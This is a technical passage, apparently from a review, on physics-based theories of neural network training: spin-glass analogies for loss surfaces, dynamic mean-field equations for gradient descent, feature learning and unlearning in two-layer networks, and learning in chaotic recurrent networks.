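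Caesar tested these choices on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with tanh networks 64 neurons wide and 96 layers deep. The standard choice $\sigma_w^2=1$ without biases gave an average accuracy of 71%. A suitable point on the uncorrected boundary gave 89% and the finite-width correction gave 90%, but the difference between these two is within the statistical error. With 32 layers, all three choices gave between 94% and 95%. So most of the benefit comes from the position along the boundary and the scaling of the first layer. The tests did not include normalisation layers or skip connections, which practical deep networks use to keep signals stable.

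### Loss surfaces and spin-glass energies

Training lowers a loss, a measure of the network's errors on the training examples. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so their motion is relaxational even if the network's activity has no energy function. The weights now change, while the examples stay fixed and act as the disorder. Gardner's calculation also treated the examples as disorder, but it did not follow how the weights reach a solution.

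Zecchina and Perrupato call it surprising that gradient methods designed for convex problems, which have no poor local minima, work so well on neural networks. In 2015 Anna Choromanska and colleagues proposed an explanation based on spin glasses. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over paths from the input to the output. Each active path contributes one input multiplied by all the weights along the path, just as each term in the $p$-spin energy multiplies $p$ spins. If paths are active at random and their inputs are independent, the loss resembles the energy of the spherical $p$-spin model, where $p$ is the number of weight layers.

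In that model, typical minima lie between the lowest energy and the threshold energy, which differ by only about 1.5% for $p=3$. If real losses were similar, it would hardly matter which of these minima gradient descent found.

The independence assumption is the weak point. A $p$-spin model with 1,000 weights and $p=3$ has about 170 million independent couplings, but 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each contain only 100,000 numbers, so the same inputs must appear in many paths. Whether a path is active also depends on the inputs and the weights.

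In 2018 Marco Baity-Jesi and colleagues tested the analogy by comparing the dynamics. They trained networks with several architectures on several data sets and measured how far the weights moved between a training time $t_w$ and a later time $t_w+t$. In an aging glass, this distance depends strongly on $t_w$. Training slowed down, and as in mean-field glasses, the weights did not have to cross barriers. But the slowing came from a growing number of flat directions. Large networks reached a loss near zero and then drifted along the bottom of the landscape, whereas an infinite $p$-spin system started at random stays above its threshold energy. Networks with too few weights for their data behaved much more like glasses. The analogy therefore seems to work less well for practical networks, which usually have many weights.

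### Gradient descent on random data

Dynamic mean-field theory can follow training without assuming that the loss is a $p$-spin energy. A single linear neuron with $d$ weights is enough to show how. It learns from $n=\alpha d$ examples, whose inputs $x_{\mu i}$ are independent Gaussian numbers of variance one. The error on example $\mu$ is

$$e_\mu=\frac1{\sqrt d}\sum_ix_{\mu i}w_i-y_\mu,$$

where $y_\mu$ is the correct output. Gradient descent in very small steps on the loss $\frac12\sum_\mu e_\mu^2$ gives

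$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=-\frac1{\sqrt d}\sum_\mu x_{\mu i}e_\mu .$$

The cavity method now requires adding both an example and a weight.

First add an example. Its inputs are independent of the weights that the neuron would have learned without it, so the neuron's prediction is Gaussian, with covariance $C(t,t')=\frac1d\sum_iw_i(t)w_i(t')$. Let $e^c(t)$ be the error of this prediction. Training on the example changes each weight by an amount proportional to $x_i$, and the next prediction multiplies that change by $x_i$ again. The squares add up, which gives

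$$e(t)=e^c(t)-\int_0^tR(t,s)\,e(s)\,ds .$$

Here $R(t,s)$ is the average response of a weight at time $t$ to a small push at time $s$. The equation relates the neuron's error on a training example to the error it would make on that example if it had not trained on it.

Next add a weight. The errors on the existing examples reach it through fresh random inputs and act as Gaussian noise $\eta$. The new weight also changes those errors, which act back on it through the same inputs:

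$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\alpha\int_0^tG(t,s)\,w(s)\,ds+\eta(t),\qquad \langle\eta(t)\eta(t')\rangle=\alpha\,\langle e(t)e(t')\rangle .$$

$G(t,s)$ is the response of an example's error at time $t$ to a small change in its prediction at time $s$. It has an immediate part, which pulls the weight towards zero, and a delayed part, which is the memory term. In a magnet, the memory term comes from products $J_{ij}J_{ji}$ of symmetric couplings. Here it comes from the squares $x_{\mu i}^2$, because each input connects a weight to an error in both directions.

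The functions $C$, $R$ and $G$ must agree with the averages that these two equations produce. For the end of training, it is enough to know the total responses to a steady push, which satisfy

$$\hat G=\frac1{1+\hat R},\qquad \hat R=\frac1{\alpha\hat G}.$$

If there are more examples than weights ($\alpha>1$), the solution is $\hat R=1/(\alpha-1)$ and $\hat G=1-1/\alpha$. The final error on each training example is $\hat G$ times the error the neuron would make if the example were new.

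If the outputs $y_\mu$ are pure noise of variance $\tau^2$, the equation for the weights gives a final variance $C=\tau^2/(\alpha-1)$. The mean squared error is then $\tau^2\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ on new examples and $\tau^2(1-1/\alpha)$ on the training examples. With two examples per weight, the error is twice the noise variance on new examples and half of it on the training examples. A neuron that always output zero would have an error of $\tau^2$ on both, so training makes the error on new examples worse. As $\alpha$ falls to 1, $\hat R$ diverges and the neuron can fit every training example exactly.

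In 2020 Francesca Mignacco and colleagues used equations of this kind to describe stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random selection of the examples at each step. Their network learned to classify points from overlapping Gaussian clouds. With a nonlinear loss, the derivative of the loss replaces the error $e$ in the integrals. The equations then have no simple solution, and one has to solve them numerically, iterating until $C$, $R$ and $G$ stop changing.

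### Learning before overfitting

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, extended this approach to a network with a hidden layer of $m$ neurons:

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^ma_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

Each $w_i$ is a unit vector of $d$ weights, and the output weights $a_i$ start equal. The inputs are Gaussian, and the correct output is a function of the input's component along a single hidden direction, plus noise of variance $\tau^2$. The number of examples is $n=\alpha md$, so $\alpha$ is again roughly the number of examples per weight.

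Their main approximation replaces the error on each example, as a function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. Because all the hidden neurons start with the same statistics, a few functions of time then describe the whole network. The most important are the output weight $a$ and the overlap $v$ of a neuron's weights with the hidden direction.

If $a$ starts at a value that does not grow with $m$, the network first learns the hidden direction. When the correct output, apart from the noise, is $\sigma$ of the input along that direction, the equations for this stage are

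$$\frac{dv}{dt}=\alpha a(1-v^2)\big[h'(v)-a\,v\,h'(v^2)\big],\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\alpha\big[h(v)-a\,h(v^2)\big],$$

where $h(c)$ is the average of $\sigma(z_1)\sigma(z_2)$ for two standard Gaussian variables with correlation $c$. They have no memory term. Training on an example hardly changes the error on that particular example, so the errors on old and new examples are equal. From a start with positive overlap, $a$ and $v$ both approach 1, and the only remaining error comes from the noise. With $h(c)=0.9c+c^3/6$, $\tau=0.3$ and the error defined as half the mean square, it falls from 0.58 for a network that always answers zero to 0.045.

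Fitting the noise takes much longer. It requires output weights of order $\sqrt m$, and after the first stage $a$ grows only at a rate of order $1/m$. At times of order $m$ or later, the training error falls towards zero while the error on new examples rises. The overlap $v$ drops to order $1/\sqrt m$, so the network loses the direction it had learned. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. Their result implies that training should stop before the network fits its examples perfectly and that, if the number of examples grows with the width, a wider network can train for longer before overfitting.

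Simulations of actual two-layer networks, with 200 inputs and stochastic gradient descent, followed the predicted curves well despite the Gaussian approximation. Montanari and Urbani also proved, under some conditions on $\sigma$ and the correct output, that overfitting cannot begin before a time of order $m^{1/4}$. This lower bound supports the separation of time scales but is far below the predicted time.

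Spin-glass dynamics appears explicitly if the correct outputs are pure noise. At times of order $\sqrt m$, each hidden neuron follows the equations of a spherical spin glass that mixes interactions of different $p$, and the neurons influence one another only through the common output weight $a$. The training error hardly changes in this stage and falls to zero later, when $a$ has grown enough. If $a$ is instead fixed at $\gamma\sqrt m$ with $\gamma$ below a threshold, the training error stays positive. Baity-Jesi and colleagues similarly found that networks with too little capacity behave like glasses.

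*Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) studies unlearning under stochastic gradient descent, also by separating fast and slow variables. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari (2026) studies how much data a network needs to learn the hidden directions at all. For a fixed number of hidden neurons, there is a threshold in the ratio $n/d$. Gradient descent first learns the directions in which the gradient is large. Once the gradient is small, the next stage of training depends on the directions in which the loss curves downward.

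### Training a chaotic network

Training a recurrent network is difficult because its activity and its weights both change over time. One way to avoid much of this difficulty is to keep the random couplings fixed and train only the weights of an output, which is a weighted sum of the activities. FORCE learning, which David Sussillo and Larry Abbott introduced in 2009, also feeds this output back into the network and changes the output weights rapidly to keep the error small from the start. The feedback adds a structured part to the random couplings.

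Urbani writes in *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (2026) that he and Samantha Fournier were the first to apply dynamic mean-field theory to FORCE learning, in their 2023 work on a simplified recurrent network. Researchers have since extended the theory to gradient descent. Clark points out that training reshapes the activity of the initial random network, so one has to understand that activity first.

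Urbani's own model contains two systems of $d$ units with the same random forces. The forces also depend on a list of control parameters, $\theta^*$ in the "teacher" system and $\theta$ in the "student". The student knows everything about the teacher except $\theta^*$. Each training step has four parts:

1. Both systems start in the same random state and run for a time $T$.
2. The difference between their final states gives the loss.
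3. An error signal runs backward in time through the student.
4. The student changes $\theta$ to reduce the loss, and the next step uses a new starting state.

For large $d$, three coupled one-unit equations describe the teacher, the student and the backward error signal. Their correlation functions depend on both kinds of time. Urbani solved them for forces that combine a term linear in $\theta$ with a random quadratic interaction between units. The solution agreed with simulations of 100 units, averaged over many draws of the forces. The overlap of $\theta$ with $\theta^*$ approached 1. If the forces depended on $\theta$ only through a quadratic term, $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$ would fit equally well, and the student would need extra time of order $\log d$ to move towards either.

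The runs lasted 0.5 and 1 time units, at most about one decay time of a single unit. The backward signals that train a chaotic network grow at the same exponential rate as small errors. In the SCS network at $g=1.5$, they grow about a hundredfold in 100 time constants. Urbani's test does not show whether learning still works over times that long. Fournier and Urbani also raise the open question of how the extra chaos that partly symmetric couplings can produce affects learning.

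### Why trained deep networks are harder

The layer-to-layer equations of Poole and colleagues apply only at the start of training. A step of gradient descent changes the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ in the next layer by an amount proportional to $\delta_i\,\phi(h_j)$, where $\delta_i$ is the error signal at neuron $i$. When the same example passes through the network again, the changes add

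$$\sum_j\delta_i\,\phi(h_j)^2$$

to the input of neuron $i$, apart from a constant factor. All the terms have the same sign. Changes of order $1/N$, much smaller than the initial weights of order $1/\sqrt N$, can therefore shift the input by an amount of order one. The error signal also depends on the weights of all the later layers, so training makes the weights of different layers depend on each other and on the examples. A central limit argument with independent weights no longer works.

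Mean-field theory can keep track of these dependencies, but the calculations are very large. In 2022 Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan derived equations that describe how very wide networks of any depth train. Their theory averages over the initial weights and keeps the training examples fixed. The unknowns are correlation and response functions for each layer, defined for every pair of examples and every pair of training times. With 100 examples and 100 time steps, one such function for a single layer has 100 million entries.

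Treating the examples as random removes the need to track pairs of examples, but the calculation still involves pairs of times. A correlation function over $K$ time steps has $K^2$ entries, and each entry requires a sum over the past, so the work grows like $K^3$. Training ten times longer takes a thousand times as much work. In Urbani's model, $K$ is the number of training steps multiplied by the number of time steps in each run.

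Random examples also leave out much of what real networks learn. In Montanari and Urbani's model, the inputs have no structure, and the output depends on only one direction in the input space. In images, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and edges, shapes and objects matter at different scales. Urbani describes training deeper networks on data with features at many scales as an open problem.
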